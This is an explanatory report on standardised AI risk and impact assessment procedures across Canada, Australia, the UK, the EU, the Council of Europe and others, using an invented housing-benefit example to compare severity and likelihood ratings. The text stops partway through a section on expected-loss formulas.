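# Standardised AI Risk Assessment: Weighing Benefits and Harms and Setting Human Oversight

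## What a standardised AI risk assessment is

A standardised AI risk assessment is a fixed procedure for judging whether an organisation may use a particular AI system, and under what conditions. A government or standards body writes the questions, the rating scales and the consequences of each rating in advance, and every team that wants to use a system works through the same steps. Governments apply these procedures mainly to software that affects decisions about people, such as who receives a benefit, a visa or a job interview. Departments cannot examine every system equally closely, so the procedures also help them spend less time on tools like grammar checkers, which Australia's procedure generally excludes, and more on systems that can stop the money someone needs for rent.

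The Ada Lovelace Institute's *AI assurance?* (2023) surveyed the available methods of assessing AI risk and found no standard process or common vocabulary. Most of the methods shared five components: identifying risks, prioritising them, planning how to reduce them, monitoring them over time and reporting the findings.

### An invented example

In this invented example, a housing department receives 100,000 claims for housing benefit a year. A system trained on past cases checks each claim and flags 5,000 as probably wrong, for example because the claimant earns more than the form states or has moved out. The department suspends payment on all 5,000. Of these flags, 4,000 are right and 1,000 are wrong. The figures are round to keep the arithmetic easy in later steps.

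An assessor can accurately describe the same errors in three ways: one flag in five is wrong, one claim in a hundred is wrongly suspended, or 1,000 valid claims a year go unpaid, at least for a time. Reporting only one of these can make the system look quite safe or quite alarming. These figures don't include the bad claims that pass unflagged, so they can't be used to calculate what share of all bad claims the system catches.

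### From description to decision

An assessment starts from a description of the system and its use. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. To answer them, a team needs to know which administrative decision the system will make or inform, who is subject to it, how long the decision's effects last and whether they are reversible. The team also needs details of the algorithm, the data and how far the system replaces an official's judgement.

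Australia's procedure begins a step earlier. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Guidance for the artificial intelligence impact assessment tool* (2025) has a team first describe its problem without mentioning AI. The team then sets out what AI would do about the problem, which alternatives exist without AI, who may be affected and what benefits it expects. The housing department's problem might be that it pays unsound claims and finds out late, and more caseworkers or a simpler claim form might solve part of it. The agency wants teams to support the expected benefits with specific metrics or a qualitative analysis. An official can check after launch whether the system stops 4,000 unsound claims a year, but not whether it provides "a more modern service".

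This description matters because the rating applies to how the software is used, not to the software alone. The same kind of model could deserve a much lower rating if the department used it to sort incoming post.

Working from the description, the team lists the ways people could come to harm, rates how severe and how likely each one is, and weighs the harms in some way against the benefits. The assessment produces a rating, a set of duties that follow from it, and a decision to go ahead, change the design or stop. In Canada, the rating determines, among other things, the type of peer review and the extent of human involvement in decisions, and the department must publish the results.

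In the *AI impact assessment tool* from Australia's Digital Transformation Agency, a team's risk ratings determine how much of the assessment it must complete. A team that rates every inherent risk low can ask the approving officer to end the assessment after four of its twelve sections. If it rates any risk medium or high, it must complete all twelve. The Australian Government's *AI use case impact assessment*, the part of its AI policy that makes the assessment compulsory, adds duties for high-risk uses. A board or senior executive must govern the use, and an agency that decides to deploy it must report it to the Digital Transformation Agency and review it at least every twelve months.

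Completing an assessment does not authorise a proposed use of AI. The Digital Transformation Agency gives agencies this warning about its own tool, and automating a decision under an Act generally requires express authority in legislation. The assessment also needs to be repeated. Canadian departments answer the questionnaire at the start of design and again before the system goes into production, then review it on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change.

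### The basic terms

Harm is injury or damage to people's health, safety, rights, livelihood or wellbeing, or to society. A claimant who falls behind with the rent because of a wrongful suspension has suffered harm. A hazard is a potential source of harm. In the housing system, it could be a set of training records from years when investigators concentrated on a few districts, or a change to the income form that nobody told the developers about. Severity is how bad a harm is if it happens. Australian officials call this "consequence" and British officials "impact". Likelihood is how probable the harm is over a stated unit. The unit matters because a wrongful suspension with a probability of 1 in 100 for a single claim is practically certain over a year of claims.

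A risk matrix is a grid that combines a likelihood level and a severity level into one rating. Inherent risk is the risk before the team adds any new safeguards, and residual risk is what remains once those safeguards are in place. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency assumes that existing standard controls are already working when inherent risk is rated, so a department with a functioning appeals desk rates its system with the desk included. Acceptability criteria are rules, set in advance, about which residual risks an organisation may tolerate. Canada's impact level is a four-step rating from I (little or no impact) to IV (very high impact).

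Canada applies that rating to automated decision systems, which make decisions about people or help officials make them. The housing system is still in this category if an official makes the final decision. A significant decision is one with legal or similarly serious effects on a person, for instance on their benefits, credit, work or housing.

Human oversight is the set of arrangements that let people understand, check, override or stop a system. Humans are in the loop if they must approve each decision, over the loop if they monitor decisions and can step in, and out of the loop if they take no part. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, is a risk in any kind of oversight.

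Explainability is how well someone can give the reasons for an output in terms a person can use, such as "your stated income differs from your employer's return". Auditability is how well an outsider can reconstruct and check what a system did and how the organisation assessed it. EU law distinguishes the provider, which develops or markets an AI system, from the deployer, which uses it. If the housing department buys its system from a software company, the company is the provider and the department is the deployer, but a department that builds its own system is both.

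The Ada Lovelace Institute uses "impact assessment" for an evaluation of good and bad effects, "risk assessment" for an evaluation of the likelihood of bad ones, and "audit" for external scrutiny, usually of a system already in use. It also found that people use these terms interchangeably.

### Two definitions of risk, and whose losses count

ISO 31000, the general risk-management guideline of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. The objectives are those of the organisation applying the guideline, and the effect may be a gain or a loss. The UK Government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026) similarly defines a risk as a potential future event that affects "your objectives", where "your" refers to a team in a government department.

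Product-safety engineers define risk as the probability of harm combined with the severity of that harm. The EU's AI Act uses this definition, as does *AI Risk Management* (2026), a draft European standard numbered prEN 18228. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are preparing the standard for companies that must comply with the Act. It is "not intended for managing risk faced by organizations".

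The choice of definition changes how an assessor treats the 1,000 wrongful suspensions. Suppose the housing department's objectives are to pay correct amounts, stay within budget and keep the public's confidence. The 4,000 correct flags serve all three. The wrong ones hardly change the department's spending over the year, since it pays the arrears later. They count as a risk to the department mainly through complaints, court cases and bad press. If most of the affected claimants never complain, this risk is small, even though they went without rent money. Under the product-safety definition, whether or not claimants complain, the assessor has to record a 1 in 100 chance, for each claim, of a harm that can range from a missed rent payment to the loss of a home.

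A department using ISO 31000 is free to adopt "no claimant loses a home through our mistake" as an objective. The British toolkit goes some way towards this, with risk categories that include unfair treatment, the chance to contest an output, and people's physical and mental well-being, as well as financial loss and legal compliance. Claimants can therefore count under either definition, but under ISO 31000 they count because the department has chosen to make their welfare an objective, and later managers can choose differently. The Ada Lovelace Institute regards "a risk to who?" as one of the most important questions in any evaluation of risk, and under the product-safety definition the answer is at least fixed before the department starts.

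That definition also has gaps. The European draft covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and includes damage to property, the environment or critical infrastructure only where that damage can affect health, safety or those rights. It leaves out public money lost on unsound claims and any benefit of catching them. ISO 31000 covers gains and losses together, which suits a government that wants its departments to take "a good risk in pursuit of benefit", in the British toolkit's words. Under a method that covers only harm, the benefits have to be considered later, when someone decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

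### Where the procedures come from

The practice of describing a project's effects before building it comes from environmental law. The US National Environmental Policy Act, in force since 1970, requires federal agencies to write a detailed statement of the environmental effects of major actions and to compare alternatives. In 1989 the US Supreme Court confirmed that this duty is procedural, so an agency that has properly studied the damage an action would do may still go ahead with it. The AI procedures partly follow this approach. For example, a Canadian department whose system reaches Level IV faces heavier duties but is not automatically banned from using it.

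The engineering method comes from medical-device makers. ISO 14971, which first appeared in 2000 and is now in its 2019 edition, requires a manufacturer to identify hazards, estimate the risk from each, judge it against criteria set beforehand, reduce it where necessary and keep collecting information once the device is in use. The draft AI standard prEN 18228 follows the same steps and takes its definition of the risk management file (the records the process produces) from ISO 14971. The medical standard defines harm as injury to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. The AI draft extends the method to fundamental rights, which it places alongside health and safety. Engineers have much less experience estimating how often a product will interfere with privacy or equal treatment than how often it will burn someone.

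A standardised AI risk assessment most closely resembles a data protection impact assessment. Since May 2018, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation has required organisations to carry out one of these before processing personal data in a way that is likely to put people's rights and freedoms at high risk. The organisation describes the processing, judges whether it is necessary and proportionate, assesses the risks to the people concerned and sets out its safeguards. If a high risk remains, it must consult the data protection authority before it starts. An EU housing department that automatically evaluates claimants and stops their payments based on the result would need such an assessment whatever the AI rules required. The Ada Lovelace Institute lists these assessments, along with longer-established practices in finance and cybersecurity, among those that AI assessment methods build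 on.

### The main methods

Some of the methods in the table below are mandatory for the organisations they cover, while others are only advisory. Canada's questionnaire is compulsory for federal departments. Australia's requirement applies to non-corporate Commonwealth entities, according to the Australian Government Architecture's *AI impact assessment tool*. These are bodies, such as departments, that are legally part of the Commonwealth. They have until 15 December 2026 to implement the requirement, and until 30 April 2027 to deal with existing uses they have not yet assessed.

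Singapore has relied on advice. The *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020), from the Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC), helps organisations decide how much people should be involved in a decision. Data Protection Report's *Singapore Updates Its Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020) describes it as voluntary. A companion framework covers agentic AI, meaning systems that plan and act with some independence. Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI) announced its launch in January 2026 in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). An update on 20 May added case studies and advice on matters such as third-party agents, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA Updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026).

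The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) is guidance for public and private bodies assessing an AI system's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation separate from the EU. The first step in a HUDERIA assessment is to ask whether AI is an appropriate answer to the problem.

ISO/IEC 42005 is an international standard that gives guidance on AI impact assessments. The AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Memorandum M-25-21, from the White House's Office of Management and Budget, sets minimum practices for federal agencies that use "high-impact" AI, including an impact assessment. California's privacy rules require businesses to assess risk before they process personal data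 in certain ways, such as using automated technology for significant decisions.

| Method | Issuer | Version | Legal force | Who fills it in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic Impact Assessment | Government of Canada | 28 May 2026 | Mandatory for federal departments | Project team, preferably multidisciplinary | Impact level I to IV, duties to match, published results |
| AI impact assessment tool | Digital Transformation Agency, Australia | 1 December 2025 | Mandatory for uses within the AI policy's scope | Assessing officer; an approving officer signs off | Low, medium or high ratings; full assessment if any is medium or high |
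| AI Risk Management Toolkit | UK Government | 8 September 2026 | Guidance | Risk management team, ideally under an AI governance officer | Workbook of scored risks, treatments and owners; monitoring dashboard |
| Model frameworks | PDPC and the media authority IMDA, Singapore | 21 January 2020; agentic AI, 20 May 2026 | Voluntary | Organisation deploying the system | Suggested level of human involvement; suggested controls |
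| AI Act with draft prEN 18228 | EU; CEN-CENELEC | Amended July 2026; draft of May 2026 | Act binding, high-risk duties postponed; draft has no force yet | Provider; public-sector deployers also assess effects on rights | Risk management file; judgement on overall residual risk |
| HUDERIA | Council of Europe | Methodology February 2025; model February 2026 | Not legally binding | Any public or private body, with a multidisciplinary team | Risk level for each possible impact; mitigation plan |
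| ISO/IEC 42005 | ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission | 2025 | Voluntary | Organisation developing or using the system | Documented impact assessment |
| AI Risk Management Framework | NIST, United States | Version 1.0, January 2023 | Voluntary | Organisation designing, developing or using the system | Ranked risks and planned responses, with no set score |
| Memorandum M-25-21 | Office of Management and Budget, United States | 3 April 2025 | Binding on federal agencies | Agency using the system | Impact assessment; the agency must stop non-compliant uses unless it grants a waiver |
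| Privacy rules on risk assessment | California Privacy Protection Agency | In force 1 January 2026 | Binding on businesses under the state's privacy act | Business processing the data | Report weighing benefits against privacy risks; filing with the agency |

The Canadian, Australian and US federal procedures bind the government's own departments, and only the AI Act and the Californian rules impose duties on private companies. In all ten rows, the organisation that builds the system or wants to use it also supplies the answers, even though it may have an interest in a low rating. The procedures also differ in how much they standardise. Canada fixes the questions, the points and the duties, while NIST lets each organisation set its own scale and risk tolerance, so two organisations can both follow the NIST framework and get results that can't be compared.

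### The AI Act's timetable in December 2026

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply. They were due on 2 August 2026 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and a year later for AI in products under the safety laws listed in Annex I. The EU postponed both dates through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI and in force since 27 July 2026. The dates are now:

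- 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, which include deciding who is eligible for public benefits;
- 2 August 2028 for AI that is itself a product under the Annex I laws, or a safety component of one;
- 2 August 2030 for high-risk systems intended for public authorities that were already on the market or in service before the duties began to apply.

The lawmakers gave two main reasons for the delay: the technical standards were late, and so were the national bodies that would supervise companies and check their systems. A provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the matching parts of the Act once the EU has published the standard's reference in the Official Journal. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated on 21 October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. One harmonised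 standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the rest were still in development. The risk-management draft, prEN 18228, went out for comment in May 2026, and following it does not yet give a provider the presumption of compliance.

If the housing department were in an EU country, a system it put into service in November 2027 would not have to comply until 2 August 2030, provided that nobody significantly changed its design after the duties began. If the department waited until January 2028, the same system would have to comply from its first day.

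## How the severity of harm is rated

An assessor in the housing department has to decide how bad it is that 1,000 people a year wrongly lose their housing benefit temporarily. Australia's government gives its assessors five severity levels, each with a written description. The Council of Europe splits severity into factors and lets each organisation decide how to grade them. EU lawmakers require some organisations to describe possible harms to people's rights, but have set no scale for rating them.

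### Australia's five levels

The Digital Transformation Agency's *Risk consequence guidance table* has five levels of severity: insignificant, minor, moderate, major and severe. The agency describes each level for eight kinds of risk: poorer access to government services; unfair discrimination; stereotyping; harm to people, businesses or the environment; loss of privacy; security risks from the data; security risks from the system itself; and damage to the government's reputation. For each kind of risk, an assessor picks the closest description, chooses a likelihood level separately, and looks up the combination in a risk matrix. The agency also wants a short explanation of each rating, including any assumptions behind it.

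The descriptions for access and discrimination, in shortened form, are:

| Level | Access to government services | Unfair discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| Insignificant | Brief inconvenience from minor technical faults; no real barrier | Almost no discernible effect; staff fix problems before they cause harm |
| Minor | Some people have difficulty; barriers are short-lived and people get extra help | Fairly isolated cases involving a small number of people |
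| Moderate | Considerable difficulty and delay for a modest number of users; some groups may fare worse | Noticeable harm to certain people or groups; the agency has to take targeted action |
| Major | Widespread inconvenience and distress, possibly involving essential services; vulnerable groups fare worse | Major, tangible harm to individuals and several communities; trust recovers only after substantial reform |
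| Severe | Lasting barriers for most users; essential services out of reach for long periods | Pervasive discrimination that severely harms a broad part of the population; public outrage |

Each description combines how badly people suffer, how many are affected, how hard the damage is to repair and how the public reacts. These often rise together, but a mistake about housing can be disastrous yet affect very few people. For example, one family might lose its home after a wrongful suspension. In the table's general category of harm, a minor consequence means "isolated incidents mildly affecting the public", and a severe one means widespread and profound harm. The family's loss is isolated but profound, so it fits neither description. The agency calls its examples illustrative, so an assessor may choose a high level for this family's loss but does not have to.

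Public reaction is an odd part of a measure of discrimination, because claimants who never complain can suffer just as much. Reputation also has its own row in the table, so an assessor who counts outrage under discrimination counts it twice. It would be safer to rate discrimination only by its effects on the people discriminated against.

### HUDERIA's four elements

The Council of Europe's *Methodology for the Risk and Impact Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024) takes its idea of severity from human rights practice. It has four elements, and organisations may reorder them or use only some.

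It normally begins with a context-based risk analysis. The team gathers basic facts about the system, then looks for conditions that make harm more likely in the setting where it will work, in its design and data, and in the way staff will use it. In the housing department, these could include a history of investigating some districts more than others, income records that arrive a month late, and caseworkers who have no time to check flags. The team then lists the possible effects on each right and each affected group, with a first estimate of how severe and probable they are.

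This analysis ends with a triage. If the system is unlikely to affect anyone's rights, the team can stop assessing it. If it could do serious harm, the team continues to the other elements or abandons the system. To decide, the team considers what the Council of Europe calls "zero questions", such as whether existing processes would solve the problem better, whether the effects would be fair across groups, and whether the organisation has enough staff and money to control the risks. According to the Council of Europe's *CAI Concludes with Final Plenary Meeting* (2025), its AI committee adopted a set of detailed questions and examples for the context-based analysis in November 2025.

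Stakeholder engagement, the next element, is optional. The team works out who has the most to lose and the least influence over the design, considers how its own background limits what it can see, sets objectives, chooses a method of consultation and carries it out. Consultation can change a severity rating considerably. An official with savings may see a six-week suspension as an inconvenience, while a claimant may know that her landlord starts eviction proceedings after one missed rent payment.

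In the risk and impact assessment, the team examines how each harm could come about, looks for harms it missed earlier, and rates them more carefully. It then writes a mitigation plan, which should aim first to avoid the harm, then to reduce it, then to restore people to their earlier position. The plan should rely on compensation only when other measures are impossible or ineffective. The housing department could avoid many wrongful suspensions by continuing to pay until a caseworker confirms the flag, or reduce the harm by suspending only the disputed part of a payment. Repaying arrears would restore some claimants to their earlier position, but others would already have lost their homes, so a promise to pay later is a poor reason for a low severity rating.

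The team repeats the assessment as the system and its surroundings change. For instance, a rise in rents could make the same six-week gap much more dangerous even if the software didn't change.

### Scale, scope and reversibility

HUDERIA treats severity as a combination of three factors, which also appear in the UN's guiding principles on business and human rights. Scale is how serious the harm is for those who suffer it. Scope is how many people suffer it and for how long. Reversibility is how fully people can return to their earlier situation, or an equivalent one, and how much effort that takes.

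An average can hide the scale of the harm to some people. If most claimants can borrow from relatives for six weeks but some have nobody to ask, the assessor should record what happens to those who can't borrow. The Council of Europe wants teams to identify who would suffer most from each harm, and to remember that poorer or marginalised people may also find it harder to recover. A person's circumstances can therefore affect both the scale and the reversibility of the harm from the same mistake.

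To rate scope, a team needs to consider the share of each group that the system harms, as well as the total. If 6,000 of the 100,000 housing claims come from people with irregular earnings, and 300 of the 1,000 wrongful suspensions fall on them, they face a 5% chance of a wrongful suspension, against about 0.7% for everyone else. Their risk is nearly seven times as high, which the total alone does not show. The Council of Europe's example of high exposure is a model for allocating public benefits, which may harm a large proportion of people on low incomes.

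In the 2026 edition, the Council of Europe gives examples of how many people a system might reach. They include a chatbot at a local organisation with 60 employees, a job-application filter handling about 10,000 applications a year, a health insurer's model covering 1.2 million people, and an identity platform covering more than 50 million. The housing system would come between the job filter and the insurer. These figures cover everyone the system deals with, but far fewer may suffer a particular harm. The local organisation's chatbot advises survivors of domestic violence on legal rights and shelter, so its mistakes could be grave even though few people use it.

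HUDERIA has no fixed levels for these factors and no formula for combining them. The Council of Europe leaves both to national authorities or project teams, who may use numbers, a matrix or written rules. It suggests that the chosen method should capture both grave harms to a few people and slight harms to many.

The same grades can rank harms differently depending on the formula. Suppose the department grades scale, scope and reversibility from 1 to 4, with 4 the worst. Late payments get 2, 4 and 2, and the rarer loss of a home gets 4, 1 and 3. Adding the grades gives 8 for both. Multiplying them gives 16 for late payments and 12 for lost homes, so late payments come first. Ranking by scale before the other factors puts lost homes first. Since the grades only express an order (a 4 need not be twice as bad as a 2), there is little reason to treat either the sum or the product as the true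 severity.

### One suspension under two methods

Suppose wrongful suspensions in the housing system last six weeks on average. Of the 1,000 claimants, 980 recover once the department pays what it owes, and 20 lose their homes.

An Australian assessor could reasonably rate access as moderate, because the table's description includes "considerable access challenges for a modest number of users". But housing benefit is an essential service for many claimants, and the people who lose it are often vulnerable, which supports a rating of major. The assessor faces a similar choice in the general category of harm. The typical claimant suffers the "noticeable negative effects" of a moderate consequence, while the 20 lost homes fit the distress and potentially lasting damage of a major one. Two conscientious assessors could therefore agree on all the facts and still choose ratings one level apart.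 Major seems the better rating, because the department can foresee the lost homes.

Under HUDERIA, the department would record late payment and loss of a home as separate harms. Late payment is moderate in scale. Its scope is 1,000 claimants and their households for about six weeks, and its reversibility is good once the arrears arrive. Loss of a home is very high in scale, with a scope of 20 households, perhaps for years. Its reversibility is poor because an equivalent home may be hard to find and children may have had to change schools.

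The Australian assessor gets an overall level that can trigger further duties, but that level can easily obscure the harm to the 20 households. The HUDERIA assessor still accounts for those households but has no overall level until the department writes a rule for producing one, and another department may write a different rule. An Australian assessor could get much of HUDERIA's advantage by rating the two harms separately, using the worse rating as the overall level, and saying so in the explanation.

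### The AI Act's fundamental rights impact assessment

Article 27 of the AI Act requires some deployers to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before they first use it. This applies to public bodies and private companies that provide public services, for most of the uses listed in Annex III but not for critical infrastructure. It also applies to banks and other companies that use AI to judge people's creditworthiness, or to assess risks and set prices in life and health insurance. A public housing department in the EU would have to do this assessment for its claims system once the postponed duties apply.

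The text of the article, which a private website reproduces in RGPD's *Fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk AI systems*, requires the deployer to set out:

- the process in which it will use the system;
- how long and how often it will use the system;
- which kinds of people and groups the system is likely to affect;
- the specific risks of harm to them, taking account of the provider's information;
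- the human oversight measures;
- what it will do if the harms occur, including its internal governance and complaint procedures.

Article 27 has no severity scale and sets no level of harm at which the deployer must stop. The housing department could write that a wrongful suspension may lead to rent arrears and eviction, and describe its complaints desk, without rating how severe an eviction is. CECU's *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the IAACT* (2025) describes the assessment as a self-assessment with few procedural requirements beyond submitting a completed template.

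The deployer must send the results to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act, and update the assessment when it goes out of date. For a similar case, the deployer may rely on an earlier assessment, including one by the provider. The July 2026 amendments (Council of the European Union, 2026) also let deployers refer to their data protection impact assessment, or copy in the relevant parts, where the two assessments overlap. This saves work, but data protection assessors may have focused more on how income records are handled than on what happens when people stop receiving the money they need for rent.

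Under the July 2026 text, the European Commission's AI Office still "shall develop" the template, with no deadline. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA)*, an undated post by the compliance vendor Regulia, reports that the Office had not published it, though the post still gives the superseded August start date. ENNHRI (2025), a network of European human rights institutions, asked the Commission to consult the public on the template's contents. Public authorities that want to start before the template is published can use an unofficial questionnaire in ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights' *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, which divides the work into five phases.

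A template could help with both paperwork and a lack of expertise. The EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights, FRA (2025), found that many organisations developing, selling or using AI in high-risk areas don't know how to assess risks to rights systematically. It also found little awareness of which rights are at stake. Deployers who have trouble recognising a rights violation will have at least as much trouble rating how severe it is, and they will need more guidance than six headings.

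### Harm to society

A list of harms to individual claimants would leave out some of the harm a system can cause. If stories about wrongful suspensions spread, families the system has never assessed may not apply for housing benefit they qualify for. If nobody can find out why payments stop, courts and elected representatives have less control over the department.

Australia's table puts individuals, communities, businesses and the environment together in one category of harm. In *HH4AI*, Ceravolo, Damiani and colleagues present an assessment method designed for the AI Act that considers effects on individuals and society separately. Assessors also consider how much effort it would take to reverse the harm and how long it lasts, then classify each scenario as relevant, partially relevant or irrelevant. Considering society separately makes it harder to overlook, although the final classification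 combines all four factors. In HUDERIA, the Council of Europe includes democracy and the rule of law as areas of concern in their own right and suggests paying particular attention to widespread and long-lasting effects on them.

Singapore's PDPC gives an example of a harm that appears only at group level. If enough investors follow the same stock-recommendation algorithm, they may buy and sell together and make the whole market more volatile, even if each recommendation is sensible for the person who receives it. But in PDPC's matrix for choosing the level of human involvement, the assessor rates harm to the individual or organisation that a decision is about. An assessor who looked only at single investors could therefore rate the severity low and miss the effect on the market. PDPC says the matrix leaves out other relevant factors, so an organisation could add this one.

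The same problem can arise with welfare payments. Suppose 100,000 people each receive housing, disability and childcare payments from three separate departments, and each department wrongly suspends payments to 1% of them every year. If the departments' mistakes are independent, the chance that someone wrongly loses all three payments in a year is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million, which amounts to about one person every ten years. If all three departments use the same model with the same faulty income records, they make the same mistakes, and 1,000 people a year lose all three payments. In both cases, each department's form shows 1,000 wrongful suspensions a year.

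An assessor could try to catch this with one of HUDERIA's broader prompts, which asks about harms that arise when a system operates alongside others with similar purposes. But the housing team may not know what the childcare department has bought. It can find out whether its supplier sells to other departments and where the income records come from, but somebody with access to all three assessments has to work out the combined effect. In the EU, the market surveillance authority could do some of this with the Article 27 notifications it receives. It would have to look for shared models and data itself, since Article 27 does not require deployers to calculate the combined harm from several systems. Deployers that reuse each other's assessments may also repeat each other's omissions.

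### Rights, money and delay on one scale

The severe harms in Australia's table include pervasive discrimination, widespread bankruptcies, major job losses, and a failure that makes a minister lose confidence in an agency. Putting such different harms on one scale is convenient for an assessor, but legal philosophers disagree about whether it makes sense to grade rights this way.

Robert Alexy argued in the 2002 postscript to *A Theory of Constitutional Rights* that courts can rate an interference with a right as light, moderate or serious, rate the importance of the competing aim in the same way, and compare the two. Requiring tobacco companies to print health warnings is a light interference with their freedom to do business, while banning all tobacco products would be a serious one. Judges have to give reasons for these ratings, and others can challenge them. On this view, an assessor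 can reasonably call a one-day delay in housing benefit a lighter interference than a six-week suspension, even if no sum of money is equivalent to either.

There are also practical arguments for a common scale. A department with ten caseworkers has to choose between checking for discrimination and paying people faster, whether or not it writes down how it compares the two. Ceravolo and colleagues use one three-level scale for all the rights in their method, and say that adding numerical indicators would make AI systems easier to compare. A shared scale also stops an organisation from measuring its financial losses carefully while describing discrimination only in vague terms.

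Jürgen Habermas objected to this kind of balancing in *Between Facts and Norms* (English edition 1996). If a right is just one more good to weigh, he argued, a large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh it, so it no longer gives people the firm protection it was meant to. He also thought there were no rational standards for the weighing, so judges would fall back on habit or arbitrary preference. In the housing department, an assessor who converted everything to money could justify any amount of discrimination against disabled claimants if the system saved enough on unsound claims.

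Alexy answered that stronger interferences need correspondingly stronger justifications, and that judges can argue rationally about both. That seems right for many of the rights that benefit systems affect. European human rights law allows proportionate limits on privacy, for instance, and deciding whether a limit is proportionate requires some idea of how serious it is. His argument is much less convincing for the prohibition of torture, which allows no exceptions. HUDERIA allows for this difference by requiring a team to consider whether the use is incompatible with respect for human rights, besides comparing benefits with risks. The team can reject the system on that ground however large the benefits are.

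Habermas's objection is also stronger against some scoring methods than others. An Australian agency rates each kind of risk separately, so a low rating for reputation can't cancel a high one for discrimination. The shared labels mostly help officials see which risks need closer examination. If the housing department instead averaged its eight scores, low risk scores for data security and reputation could hide serious discrimination. If the system were flagging claimants because of their ethnicity, the department should remove that rule before rating any risks.

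## How the likelihood of harm is estimated

After judging how bad a harm would be, an assessor estimates how likely it is to happen. The UK Government offers its departments a scale of five likelihood levels, numbered 1 to 5, each with a percentage range. Australia has used the same names for the five levels but different range limits, in a table attached to the Digital Transformation Agency's *Risk consequence rating advice* from the 2024 pilot of its assessment.

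| Level | UK toolkit | Australian pilot |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Rare | Under 5% | Under 5% |
| 2. Unlikely | 5–20% | 5–30% |
| 3. Possible | 20–50% | 31–60% |
| 4. Likely | 50–80% | 61–90% |
| 5. Almost certain | Over 80% | 91% and above |

British officials call a harm with a 25% probability "possible", while Australian officials call it "unlikely". Teams that share only these words, without the probabilities, can easily misunderstand each other.

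### The missing unit

The British guidance doesn't specify the base for its percentages. In the housing example, the department wrongly suspends 1% of claims, so the harm is at level 1 for any single claim. But if the errors are independent, the probability of at least one wrongful suspension among n claims is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. This probability passes 5% at the 6th claim, 20% at the 23rd, 50% at the 69th and 80% at the 161st. The department receives about 274 claims a day, so the harm reaches level 5 on the first day when measured across all claims.

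The likelihood level depends on the unit used. One flag in five is wrong, which is on the border between levels 2 and 3. A family that claims every year for ten years has a 9.6% chance of at least one wrongful suspension, which is level 2. All of these figures are correct, but because British teams multiply the likelihood score by an impact score, the choice of unit alone can change the result fivefold.

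Most other methods leave the same gap. The Australian pilot table refers to "the foreseeable future", which could be a month or a decade. The current guidance, the Digital Transformation Agency's *Inherent risk assessment*, has officials rate likelihood for the whole use of the AI system. This suggests estimating likelihood across all claims, but the guidance sets no period. The EU's AI Act mentions the probability of harm without a unit, and HUDERIA and the NIST framework leave the scale to the organisation. Teams completing the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* avoid the problem because they don't state a probability.

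Aviation regulators specify the unit in which they measure the likelihood of failure. The US Federal Aviation Administration, for example, requires failures that would prevent a safe landing to occur less than once per billion flight hours. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) converts this limit to one catastrophe in 114,155 aircraft years.

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) offers a simple template that would solve most of the problem for AI: "Among [S] that [O], how many [R] per [T]?" The letters stand for the subject, the opportunity for harm, the risk event and the timeframe. The template was designed for tracking incidents, but it also suits forecasts. The housing department could ask, "Among the claims that the system checks, how many does the department wrongly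 suspend per year?" The answer, about 1,000 in 100,000, is more useful than any of the five levels. If the department halved its mistakes to 500, the count would show the improvement, but the ratings would stay at level 1 per claim and level 5 per year.

### Four sources of evidence

The UK Government acknowledges that new AI projects have little history to go on, so it wants teams to combine four kinds of evidence.

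Historical data come from the existing service. The housing department could look up how often caseworkers suspended valid claims before it had the system, and how many of those families lost their homes. These records provide a baseline and may be the only evidence of what happens to people after a suspension. However, they don't cover new kinds of mistake that the system might make, such as flagging everyone whose employer has changed its payroll software.

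In model analysis, developers measure how well the system performs on test cases. The toolkit suggests accuracy, precision and recall for a system that sorts cases into classes. Precision is the share of flags that are right, which is 80% here, and recall is the share of unsound claims that the system catches. Accuracy is the share of all claims that the system classifies correctly, and it can be misleadingly high when unsound claims are rare. If 5,000 of the 100,000 claims are unsound, a program that approved everything would be 95% accurate. None of these measures covers the effect of a mistake on a claimant.

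Expert judgement can fill some of these gaps. For example, a housing lawyer may know how quickly local landlords go to court, which testing the software would not reveal. But the lawyer may never have seen this system make a mistake, and a developer who has seen many may know nothing about evictions.

The fourth source is experimentation and monitoring, mostly in trials before full launch. A trial can show how the software, the staff and real claims work together, but it is a poor way to detect rare harms. In the example, 20 claimants in 100,000 lose their homes, so there is an 82% chance that nobody in a trial of 1,000 claims would lose one. Even if nobody did, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3% at the 95% confidence level, or 300 lost homes a year. If the department sensibly keeps paying everyone during the trial, nobody can lose a home because of it, so the trial provides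 no direct evidence about evictions.

### From an error rate to a harm

Developers can measure an error rate before launch, but the department needs the probability of harm. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, connect the two with this formula for the expected loss per decision:

expected loss = P(failure) × P(harm given failure and the level of automation) × expected severity of the harm

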